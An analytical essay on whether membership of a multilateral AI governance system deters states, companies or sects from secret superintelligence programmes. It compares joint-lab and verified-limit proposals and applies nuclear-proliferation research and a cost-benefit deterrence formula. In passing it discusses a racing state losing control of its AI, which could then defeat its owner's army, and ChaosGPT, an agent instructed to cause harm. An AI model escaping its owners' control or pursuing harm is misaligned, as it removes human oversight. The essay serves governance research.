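# Breakaway AI programmes and whether membership of a multilateral system deters them

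## What a breakaway programme is and what it would break away from

A breakaway AI programme is an effort to build superintelligence outside a multilateral system that governs such work, and against its rules. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither superintelligence nor such a system exists, but since 2023 researchers have published several detailed designs for the system. Some would allow only a joint lab, owned and overseen by several states, to develop the most advanced AI. Others would limit what any country may train and let rival states check on one another. Both kinds of design face the objection that a state or group could run a secret programme, and that the states that had kept the rules might learn of it too late. Much therefore depends on whether joining such a system makes defection less attractive to those who could attempt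 it.

The Trump administration has recently also used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean artificial intelligence in general, according to the US broadcaster VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An American statement about SI may therefore concern nothing more advanced than today's chatbots.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that performs at human level across all cognitive work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect AGI to come before superintelligence and perhaps to speed its arrival, because AIs that can do AI research might produce far stronger successors within months or a few years. A breakaway programme might therefore need to rely on human researchers only to reach AGI.

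### Compute, weights and defection

Such a programme would need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. The chips are specialised. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of one model, Nvidia's H100, at $40,000, while Scher and colleagues give about $500,000 for sixteen of them in 2025, or about $31,000 each. Compute is also measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100.

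Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations or FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The count is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because algorithms and data improve every year, so the same number of steps produces a more capable model.

During training, the chips adjust hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called the model weights. These weights are the trained model, so anyone who copies the file containing them has the model without paying to train it, though they still need chips to run it. A breakaway programme could therefore start by training a model or by stealing one, and a system that monitors only large training runs would not detect the theft.

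Defection means breaking the system's limits, whether secretly as a member, openly by leaving, or as an outsider who never joined. The term is awkward for outsiders, who have broken no promise, but it covers them because limits that bind only signatories would not stop others from building superintelligence.

### Four kinds of defector

A member that secretly cheats keeps its seat, its benefits and its knowledge of how the inspectors work, but it has to hide chips, buildings and people for as long as the programme lasts. Governments are better placed to do this than anyone else. One participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's plan for a US-China agreement, argued that the American and Chinese governments could probably build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than outsiders could.

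A member that leaves openly has no need to hide its programme, but the other members know at once, and it is betting that it can finish before they respond. If the members share a laboratory, the host country could also break away by seizing it. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill plans for the risk that the United States takes full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. He proposes kill switches in the data centres that the leaders of every founding state could access and, if the technology allows, encrypted weights that the founders hold in parts and can unlock only if two thirds of them agree. Without some safeguard of this kind, a host that defected would immediately control the most advanced system in the world.

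A state that never joins the system gives up nothing it already had and admits no inspectors. Such a state matters most after the leaders in AI have stopped, because their restraint gives it time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, they estimate that the pause would hold until the next closest actor caught up, likely in a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

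A non-state group, such as a company, a sect, or a faction of a laboratory or an army, could also run a breakaway programme. Agreements between governments affect such groups only through domestic law and policing. In 2023 the compute researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips for a state-of-the-art model. Those actors would include the large technology companies but almost no sects. This limit matters less for a faction inside a laboratory, which may already have access to a model's weights. In May 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a US-China "protocol" to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state groups, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Non-state groups are not always distinct from other defectors, since a government that knows about a company's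 hidden data centre and does nothing is in effect cheating.

### Two joint labs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is an early full statement of the joint-lab idea. It proposes a consortium that would be the only institution allowed to train models above a set amount of compute, with a suggested threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. A global moratorium would outlaw such runs everywhere else. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, would be unaffected. Each signatory government would order the cloud-computing companies on its territory to block oversized runs, and the signatories would verify one another's enforcement, possibly by inspecting hardware as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The signatories would also deny advanced chips and chip-making equipment to non-signatories and to members that broke the rules. The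 paper sets no voting rule for the consortium's decisions and does not address political feasibility. In *Taking control* (2023), another statement of the same idea, innovation would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had determined that it was safe and beneficial.

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" proposes a joint lab and specifies how its members would vote. It is named after the satellite consortium that governments founded in 1964. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included for their place in the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. The project would contract one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would need its approval to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project, and would have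 to accept oversight to verify that those models could not do much to automate AI research. The draft treaty does not name an inspectorate for this. Votes would be allocated by equity, with 52% for the United States, 15% shared among the other founders, up to 23% for later buyers, and 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that keep the rules and so receive benefits whether or not they are full members. Ordinary business would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide it alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

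MacAskill lists enforcement among the major decisions, which need a two-thirds vote. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could veto any enforcement against itself, leaving only the kill switches and divided weights to restrain it. MacAskill presents the scheme as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. He defends the American majority on grounds of feasibility, because he thinks the most likely alternative is that the United States dominates AI without any partners.

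### Two verified limits

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, would create no laboratory and would bar everyone from building superintelligence, jointly or alone, until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Existing models could stay in use. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these could make it possible to train dangerous models with permitted amounts of compute. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate the world's AI chips, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to them. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored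 facility. A technical body would coordinate verification, but the United States and China would each also verify by their own means, because neither would trust the other's word. An Executive Council, initially made up of those two countries, would govern the agreement. It could expand, although Scher and colleagues want few parties so that the rules can change quickly.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its AI forecasts, is a year-by-year scenario intended as a recommendation, not a prediction. Existing American and Chinese companies would continue training models. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that they could do so only in licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each country's auditors would inspect the other's work. Auditors in chip factories would make sure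 that new chips went to these sites. The two governments would cap model capabilities and raise the cap at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the most gifted humans and put those systems to work on safety, with superintelligence following around 2040. Other countries would take part as something close to non-voting observers. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready, and the AI Futures Project accepts that a small share of existing chips would escape the count.

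It is much less clear how the two governments would agree on the ceiling. In a 2031 episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until Xi Jinping accepts a ban that applies to both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that treaties exist to replace this sort of contest with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. It argues that states would hesitate to sign a deal whose final sanction is for each side to destroy the other's compute, with no agreed steps before that. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, that better ideas were welcome, and that open research plus case-by-case bargaining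 would still improve on the present. That may be so, but the lack of a procedure matters particularly for defection. A dangerous AI project may be harder to identify than a missile launch, which radar can detect, because experts may disagree about whether the project is dangerous. Without a rule for settling such a dispute, the two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a breach had happened.

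What counts as a breakaway programme depends on where the limit is set. A new training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would violate the MIRI draft and exceed the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested, but it would be 250 times smaller than the threshold in MacAskill's treaty. The designs also differ in what a departing state could take with it. MAGIC would concentrate the strongest models in one institution, so a member that left would have to build a rival or steal what it needed. Under Plan A, both superpowers keep their own companies, engineers and data centres, so either could leave and begin at the frontier the same day. The MIRI draft also leaves chips on national soil, but it holds the frontier at a much lower level, so a departing state would have more development left to do.

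### Where governments stand in December 2026

Governments have adopted none of these designs. No joint lab exists, and no binding international agreement limits the training of advanced AI.

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. At a Washington summit in September they settled its form, with a further exchange due in November and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements, which were nearly identical except that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that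 the two would then need a common threshold for passing the reports on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

At home, the Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, the president and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditing (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord does not bind other states.

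The autumn brought few firmer commitments. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, despite Beijing's protests. When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for joint efforts against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no mention of that agreement in any written statement from the talks. Trump said in Shenzhen that the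 United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Semafor noted in its coverage of Plan A that Beijing says it is speeding up plans for a global AI cooperation organisation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has changed his view of what should happen first. In a July interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised, he favoured regulating AI in the United States and then inviting China to match those rules. He argued that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so an American slowdown would also slow China even before any treaty.

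## Why a state or group would start a secret programme

A government would need a strong reason to run a secret programme, because it would have to pay for it, hide it, and accept that discovery could end its membership of the multilateral system and perhaps start a war. It might want the power that superintelligence could bring, or fear that somebody else would get that power first. A ruler might want to protect his own position or raise his country's standing, and a private group might act out of conviction or for money. Membership would weaken some of these motives much more than others.

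### The prize of sole possession

A state might hope to win one of two degrees of military advantage from AI, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. With what they call subnuclear dominance, the state could subdue its rivals, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure, but nuclear deterrence would still hold. With a strategic monopoly, it could ignore its rivals' nuclear weapons too. AI might reveal the position of every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, or make possible a missile defence that no retaliatory strike could get through. The fate of other countries would then depend on what the monopolist wanted. Nobody has built any of these things, and Hendrycks and colleagues offer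 them as possibilities.

They think superintelligence would matter more than any single weapon because it could speed up all military invention, including the development of better AI. In their illustration, one AI does world-class AI research 100 times as fast as a human, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. A modest lead could then become a very large one, which they think might last for years or indefinitely.

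The prize would be this large only if the leader pulled ahead quickly. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if military capability improved gradually, other states could keep pace with their own programmes or intervene before the leader won. A state would also have to manufacture the weapons its AI designed, and the factories would be hard to hide.

Membership can do little to make a strategic monopoly less desirable. Members would share the joint lab's medicines, revenue and restricted models, but a monopoly is valuable because nobody else has it, so no shared benefit can match it. A joint lab could, however, make a monopoly harder to achieve. In the plan that William MacAskill wrote for Forethought, the lab would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to stay decisively ahead. A secret programme would then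 probably remain behind the lab. An agreement that only limits training would leave nobody far ahead, so the first state to break it successfully might gain a monopoly.

### Fear of cheats and fear of the lab

A state might start a programme out of fear, even if it had no wish to dominate anyone. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they arm in turn. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) compares three explanations for the spread of nuclear weapons, one of which, the "security model", relies on this mechanism. During the Second World War, the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all started atomic bomb programmes. None of them was certain that a bomb was possible, but all of them knew that others might be working on one. According to the security model, the American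 bomb led to the Soviet one, the Soviet threat to the British and French ones, China's bomb to India's, and India's to Pakistan's.

Inspections could interrupt such a sequence by showing each state that its rivals have no programme. The more dangerous a state thinks its own programme would be, the less reassurance it would need. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States could soon build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and it regards Chinese domination as just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, because it prefers a 10% risk of disaster to a 20% one.

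In this example, membership would change the decision if inspections persuaded Washington that the chance of a Chinese programme was below 10%. A government that trusted its own engineers more would need better inspections. If it put its own risk of losing control at 1%, inspections would have to persuade it that the chance of a Chinese programme was below 1%.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a moratorium could reassure rival powers. They argue that without verification, each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work, and that armies want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid. They would rather rely on each power's ability to sabotage the others' projects.

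States may also fear what inspections would reveal. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because it is hard to prove compliance without revealing secrets that an enemy could use. Rivals still sometimes find acceptable terms, as Argentina and Brazil did when they opened their nuclear plants to each other. Katzke and Futerman think states could do the same for superintelligence, for example by keeping the chips that run military AI away from the sites that inspectors visit. They also expect work on superintelligence to be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI, but that is less convincing now that companies train general-purpose models for ordinary customers in some of the world's largest data centres.

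States could come to fear the joint lab itself. Under MacAskill's treaty, the United States, with 52% of the votes, and the other founders would together have just enough votes to take major decisions, such as which goals to train into the models and when to deploy them. MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to let China be a founder. Even if China bought all the equity on offer to later members and won over every country in good standing, the founders could still outvote it if they voted together. The kill switches and divided weights would not help China much, because only founders would control them.

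Countries in good standing would also receive commitments that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, but they would have to trust a laboratory in which they had little say. MacAskill expects that governments which believed AGI was close would see a risk of "total disempowerment" if another country built it first. He suggests that they might threaten to build their own AGI, or even to attack data centres, if the United States went ahead alone. He gives this as a reason for the United States to share control, but a state outside a lab that the United States mostly controlled would have a milder version of the same fear.

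A joint lab would therefore make the prize harder to win but give outsiders a new reason to try. Verified limits would not give them that reason, because they create no dominant lab, but they would do less to make the prize hard to win.

### Regime survival and status

Fear of foreign enemies does not explain every weapons programme. In Sagan's domestic politics model, politicians and officials promote nuclear weapons because the programme serves their own interests. In his norms model, a state acquires nuclear weapons, or gives them up, to symbolise its modernity and identity. Sagan thinks each model explains some cases well and others badly. The security model, in which states arm against foreign threats, fits South Africa, which built six bombs in the 1980s and destroyed them in 1991, after the risk of a Soviet-backed attack had almost disappeared. Niv Farago (2025), in *Examining contending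 explanatory models of nuclear proliferation*, replies that security concerns also lie behind the domestic and normative pressures, so the other two models cannot replace the security model.

If domestic interests drive AI programmes too, an army or a national laboratory might press for a secret one to protect its budget, even if the country would be safer without it. A joint lab could employ some of the people involved, whereas a strict limit would close their projects. Membership could also confer status, because restraint can mark a state as modern as much as a weapon can, but this would depend heavily on the terms. Under Plan A, most countries would be close to non-voting observers, which is unlikely to satisfy a government that wants to be recognised as a great power.

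Rulers may also want weapons to stay in office. *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) argues that this motive is particularly strong in personalist dictatorships, where neither a party nor the army can restrain the leader. Such a leader often weakens his own army, since capable generals could overthrow him. A nuclear programme puts the new military power in the hands of scientists instead, and a finished bomb may deter foreign governments from removing him. He can also spend heavily on it without persuading anyone, as North Korea did in the 1990s while many of its people starved.

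Way and Weeks tested this argument on data from 1946 to 2009. For most of the period they measured personalism with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. They used two lists of nuclear programmes because researchers disagree about when some programmes began. Their main models controlled for how many countries border a state, which affects its security but which a dictator is unlikely to have caused. They left out alliances and past conflicts because the type of regime may have influenced them.

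An earlier draft, Way and Weeks (2012), reports that on one list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% of the years they were in power, compared with 2.7% for all other regimes. On the other list, the figures were 7% and 2.1%. When Way and Weeks added controls and excluded countries with very small economies, the odds that a personalist regime was pursuing the bomb were about five or six times those of other regimes, depending on the list.

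Those figures could be misleading if dictators' programmes simply take longer, because each extra year adds to the count. Way and Weeks therefore also examined only the starts of programmes. In one of these models, a personalist regime was about two and a half times as likely as other regimes to start a programme in a given year. This estimate is much less certain because it is based on only 15 to 17 starts, and it was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level in some versions of the model.

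This kind of research generally warrants caution too. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) tested 31 variables that earlier studies had treated as important causes. Only a minority explained the historical pattern well, and even fewer improved predictions. A weak correlation does not prove that a variable has no effect, but Bell's results justify little confidence in exact multiples.

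Leaders' backgrounds may matter too. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann and his co-author (2015) report that former rebels are especially likely to seek nuclear weapons once in power. They argue that this is because former rebels value national independence and don't trust allies to protect them. Such leaders would probably distrust a joint lab's promises as well.

A ruler who fears losing power may care much less about access to medicines or AI models than about protection from his enemies. Recent history gives him reason to doubt promises of protection. According to Way and Weeks, North Korea accelerated its nuclear programme after seeing what happened to Saddam Hussein. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's programme in 2003, and in 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed him. A joint lab would have to offer such rulers a guarantee they believed, but other members might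 not want to protect a dictator from his own people.

A country's type of government can also change after it joins. Way and Weeks classify China as personalist under Mao but not under Jiang Zemin, so a state could join under leaders who face constraints and later have one who does not. Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studies the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, observes in CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* that many dictatorships are now becoming personalist. She also notes that some dictators who sought the bomb "failed spectacularly", so a strong motive does not make a programme likely to succeed.

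### Ideology and profit

Private groups care less about national security and status, but some might want superintelligence because of their beliefs. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about people who would deliberately release a capable AI without safeguards. ChaosGPT, an early AI agent instructed to cause harm, achieved nothing, but a much stronger system might succeed. Giving its government cheaper medicines would not persuade a sect such as Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, to abandon such a plan.

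Other ideological defectors might mean well. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people who oppose all controls on AI chips because they believe such controls would concentrate power and make a world government possible. These people also want companies to keep publishing the weights of advanced models. Someone who held these views might see a joint lab as the main danger and an independent programme as a defence against it. Offering such a person a share in the lab's benefits would not address the objection.

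Profit is an easier motive to deal with. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some of the world's most powerful corporations were already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence. A ban would destroy much of that investment's value. MacAskill's plan would soften the loss by letting companies that won no contract from the joint lab buy non-voting equity in it. Plan A would also leave companies with a business to protect, whereas the MIRI draft would stop them from developing much stronger models.

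A company would also find it hard to earn money from a secret model, because it could not advertise the model or sell access to it, though it might use it to trade shares or design products. Companies with contracts from the joint lab would have good reason to follow the rules. Companies that failed to win one would have less reason, as would a small group of employees who hoped to control the technology themselves.

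### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state which raced to superintelligence would endanger the things it was trying to protect. Like those who want the United States to race, they start by assuming that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival.

On these assumptions, a race could easily cause a war. If superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, rivals would have a reason to attack the leading project before it finished. The leader could avoid an attack only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it kept its progress secret, or if the race was so close that its rivals expected to win. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is unlikely to last, because such a project would need a lot of electricity, chips and researchers.

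The leading country might also lose control of its AI system. A decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control, and competition would encourage the country to take shortcuts. If the system could defeat every other army, it could also defeat its owner's army once out of control. If it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over foreigners. They could use it to carry out a coup, so an American victory might end the country's liberal democracy instead of protecting it.

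Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face what game theorists call a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. They illustrate this with numbers, in which a higher number means a better outcome. If both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. A state that races alone gets 2, while the state that held back gets 0. (Their table fits this description only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

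With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance, or about 11%, that the other will too. Even quite poor verification could then work. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff to a state that races alone, which is 2 here. If that payoff is T, the threshold is 1/(11 − T), which rises to 50% when T is 9 and to 91% when T is 9.9. If T is above 10, the state does better by racing whatever the other does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

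Katzke and Futerman set T low because they think even a lone racer would face war, loss of control of its AI and the collapse of its political system. A government that did not share those beliefs would set T higher. It might think that its engineers could control the AI and that its programme would stay hidden. It might also want to dominate its rivals, a motive the model excludes by assuming that states seek security, not expansion. That assumption is fair in a reply to Americans who say they want to race only in self-defence, but it makes the model a weaker guide to who might cheat.

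The danger to democracy would not deter a ruler who wanted more power at home, but he might worry about who would operate the system. Way and Weeks suggest that dictators like nuclear programmes partly because scientists, unlike generals, cannot use their new military power against the regime. Scientists who ran a superintelligence perhaps could, so a dictator might be more afraid of having one than of having a bomb.

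A successful defector would also keep most of the gains, while everyone would suffer if it lost control of its AI. A defector acting selfishly would ignore the harm to other countries, so it may accept a risk that is far too high for the world as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a risk of more than 10% if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought the first atomic bomb should not be tested if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was more than three in a million. A ruler who expected to lose power and be killed anyway might accept much more than 10%.

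Some people worry less about secret programmes because they think the United States and China would agree to strict limits only if both feared superintelligence, in which case neither would want to build it in secret. This is plausible for a leap straight to superintelligence but less so for smaller violations. A frightened government would want a low limit on everyone's AI capabilities, but might still see an advantage in having models slightly above that limit while its rival stayed below it. Governments do sometimes keep promises when cheating would benefit them, but they do so out of honour or habit rather than fear of AI.

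The reply also covers only governments that signed out of fear. A country might join for the benefits, or because stronger countries pressed it to, without believing that superintelligence was especially dangerous. A later government might not share its predecessor's fears, and the terms of the agreement might let it leave quickly. Sagan notes that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice if they invoke their supreme national interest. States that never joined have given no sign of being afraid, and neither have companies or sects. Most of these actors would have far fewer chips than the United States or China. A faction inside a leading laboratory or a superpower's government might not face that limit, and it could start a secret programme even if its government was afraid of one.

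## How a would-be defector weighs cheating against membership

A government with a strong motive to build superintelligence might still keep the rules. It would compare what it receives as a member with what it could expect from a secret programme, which might succeed, fail unnoticed or be discovered. A simple formula can show how much the benefits of membership affect that comparison, and which quantities in it matter most. Nobody has measured those quantities, so the formula cannot predict what a particular government would do.

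### The formula

Let B be the value of everything a state receives as a member in good standing, and W the value to that state of building superintelligence first. If other states catch it trying to build superintelligence, it loses its membership benefits and suffers a further penalty P. Let d be the chance that they catch it before it succeeds, and s the chance that it succeeds if they don't catch it. A state that neither joins nor builds gets zero.

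A member that complies gets B. If a member cheats, there is a chance d that the others catch it, and it then loses its benefits and pays P. If they do not catch it, it has a chance s of winning W. Otherwise the programme fails in secret and the state goes on receiving B. Cheating from inside is therefore worth:

(1 − d)(sW + (1 − s)B) − dP

A state that stays outside and builds has no benefits to fall back on, so its programme is worth:

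(1 − d)sW − dP

Cheating from inside pays if it is worth more than B. Rearranging the terms gives this condition:

(1 − d)s(W − B) > d(B + P)

A would-be defector compares the expected gain from cheating with the expected loss. The expected gain is the chance of winning undetected multiplied by how much better off a winner is than a loyal member. The expected loss is the chance of discovery multiplied by what a discovered cheat loses.

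### A worked example

The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose B and P are both 10, W is 100, the chance of discovery is 30%, and an undiscovered programme has a 10% chance of success. The first row of the table shows what each choice is worth, and the other rows change one number at a time.

| Case | Complying | Cheating from inside | Building outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 | 10.3 | 4 |
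| Benefits doubled (B = 20) | 20 | 16.6 | 4 |
| Chance of success halved (s = 5%) | 10 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| Prize ten times larger (W = 1,000) | 10 | 73.3 | 67 |

With the starting values, the benefits are large enough that the state would rather join and comply than build outside the system. Once it has joined, however, it does slightly better by cheating. The margin is small, so either doubling the benefits or halving the chance of success is enough to make compliance the better choice.

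If the prize is worth 1,000, small changes no longer deter cheating. The other members would have to raise the benefits, B, from 10 to about 181, reduce the chance of success below 0.9%, raise the chance of discovery above 83%, or raise the penalty above 221. Which row is closest to reality depends largely on whether superintelligence would give its owner a useful lead or lasting dominance.

Benefits are a weak deterrent to cheating because a member that cheats undetected still receives them. It loses them only if the others catch it, or if it wins and no longer needs them. In the example, there is a 37% chance that one of these happens, so each extra unit of benefits adds only 0.37 to the advantage of complying over cheating, compared with 1 to the advantage of complying over building outside. A benefits package can therefore be generous enough to fill a joint lab with members and still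 leave some of them better off cheating.

The formula also assumes that members and outsiders face the same chance of discovery, but inspectors would probably catch members more easily. Suppose the prize is 1,000 and inspectors would catch a cheating member 90% of the time, while outsiders still face a 30% chance of discovery. Cheating from inside would be worth only 1.9, so members would comply and get 10. But building outside would still be worth 67, so a tempted state would stay out. Strict inspections of members are therefore of limited use unless intelligence agencies can also find programmes in countries that admit no inspectors.

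### Getting states to join and getting them to comply

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, also distinguishes joining from complying. He treats the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a contract between the nuclear powers and all other states. The nuclear powers offer a reward for joining, such as access to the peaceful by-products of nuclear research, and threaten one sanction against states that stay out and another against members they catch cheating.

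In Verdier's model, a state joins if the reward and the sanction against outsiders are together worth at least the bomb's value to that state minus the cost of building it. The state complies only if the reward and the sanction against cheats are together worth at least that amount divided by the chance of catching a cheat. If the bomb is worth 10 to a state after building costs and inspectors catch 30% of cheats, it takes incentives worth 10 to make the state join and about 33 to make it comply.

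Harsher treatment of outsiders can make cheating worse. Verdier explains that such treatment brings in states that want the bomb more and would otherwise have stayed out, so the nuclear powers must also threaten cheats more severely. In the worked example, a larger penalty for outsiders would likewise make building outside less attractive but leave the value of cheating from inside at 10.3.

Offering every state the same terms would be wasteful, because the reward would have to satisfy the most reluctant state and all the others would receive more than they needed. Verdier finds that the nuclear powers do best by using the Non-Proliferation Treaty alone for states that give up little, adding separate deals such as security guarantees for harder cases, and excluding and punishing the few states that would demand too much to join. A joint lab might similarly offer modest benefits to all its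 members and reserve larger ones for states that could plausibly build superintelligence. Other members might resent seeing states rewarded for being dangerous.

Verdier assumes that everyone knows how much each state wants the bomb, and that states believe one another's promises and threats. The founders of a joint lab could not count on either assumption being true.

### Private groups

A private group is not a member of the system, so it receives the benefits of membership, B, only through its host state. A sect in a member country would get the same medicines as its neighbours whether or not it obeyed the rules. If other countries cut off the benefits because of the sect's programme, most of the loss would fall on people outside the sect. The sect's own share of the loss would be close to zero, so B can be left out of the condition for cheating, which becomes (1 − d)sW > dP.

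With the starting values, the left side is 7 and the right side is 3, so the group would build. But a 10% chance of success is a high estimate for most groups, and if the chance were below about 4%, the penalty alone would deter them. This assumes they fear the penalty, which some believers might not.

Benefits can still have an indirect effect. If the other members hold a government responsible for what happens on its territory, it could lose all of B because of a hidden data centre it failed to find. It would have a good reason to search for such programmes and punish the people behind them, which raises d and P for the group. It could also pass benefits on selectively, for instance by giving contracts and model access only to companies that let auditors in. None of this would work if the government secretly supported the group.

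### Paying a state not to build

The formula treats B as fixed, but in practice governments would bargain over it. *Bargaining over the Bomb* (Spaniel, 2019) studies deals in which one state makes concessions so that another will not build nuclear weapons, such as the exchange Barack Obama urged Iran to accept in 2009. Existing theories implied that strong states have no reason to make concessions to weak ones, but Spaniel's model showed that such deals could work.

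In the model, a state that could build the bomb bargains repeatedly with a rival over something they both want. The bomb would let the state demand a larger share, but it would first have to pay for the weapons. The rival can therefore offer it slightly less than that share not to build. Suppose they divide 100 units of revenue a year, and the bomb would raise the state's share from 20 to 50 but cost the equivalent of 10 a year. Building would leave the state with 40 and the rival with 50. If the rival offered 45 instead, it would keep 55, and both would be better off than if the state built the bomb. The deal lasts because the state would start building if the payments stopped.

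Such a deal is necessary only in some circumstances. In the chapter *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, Spaniel finds that a state will not build weapons if its rival can credibly threaten to attack first, or if the weapons cost more than they are worth. In both cases the rival need not offer anything. Concessions matter between these extremes. According to *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), the cost must be small enough for the state to bear but large enough that it wants to avoid it.

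If weapons are very cheap to build, a rival may have to concede so much to prevent them that it would rather fight. In a blog debate about the Iraq War, Spaniel argues that weapons inspections can then help both sides. Inspectors watch the easiest and cheapest places to build, so a state that cheats has to use more expensive ones. A smaller offer is then enough to prevent building, and the rival is willing to make it. A state may therefore gain by making its own weapons programme more expensive. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro replied that inspections work mainly by providing information, because a state that expects its rival to find out and attack will not build.

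The worked example left out the cost of a secret programme. A programme that cost K whether or not it succeeded would add K to the right side of the condition. When the prize is 100, a cost above 0.3 would deter cheating. When the prize is 1,000, the cost would have to exceed 63, more than six times the value of the benefits.

Spaniel's most encouraging result is that a large enough offer can prevent building even if the rival cannot see what the state is doing, but this does not carry over well to superintelligence. The rival has to offer roughly what the weapons would win, and a state with a strategic monopoly might be able to take almost everything. The rival would then have to give up almost everything in advance, so it might prefer to attack. The formula gives a similar result. If the chance of discovery is zero and the programme costs nothing, cheating is worthwhile whenever W is greater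 than B, however unlikely the programme is to succeed.

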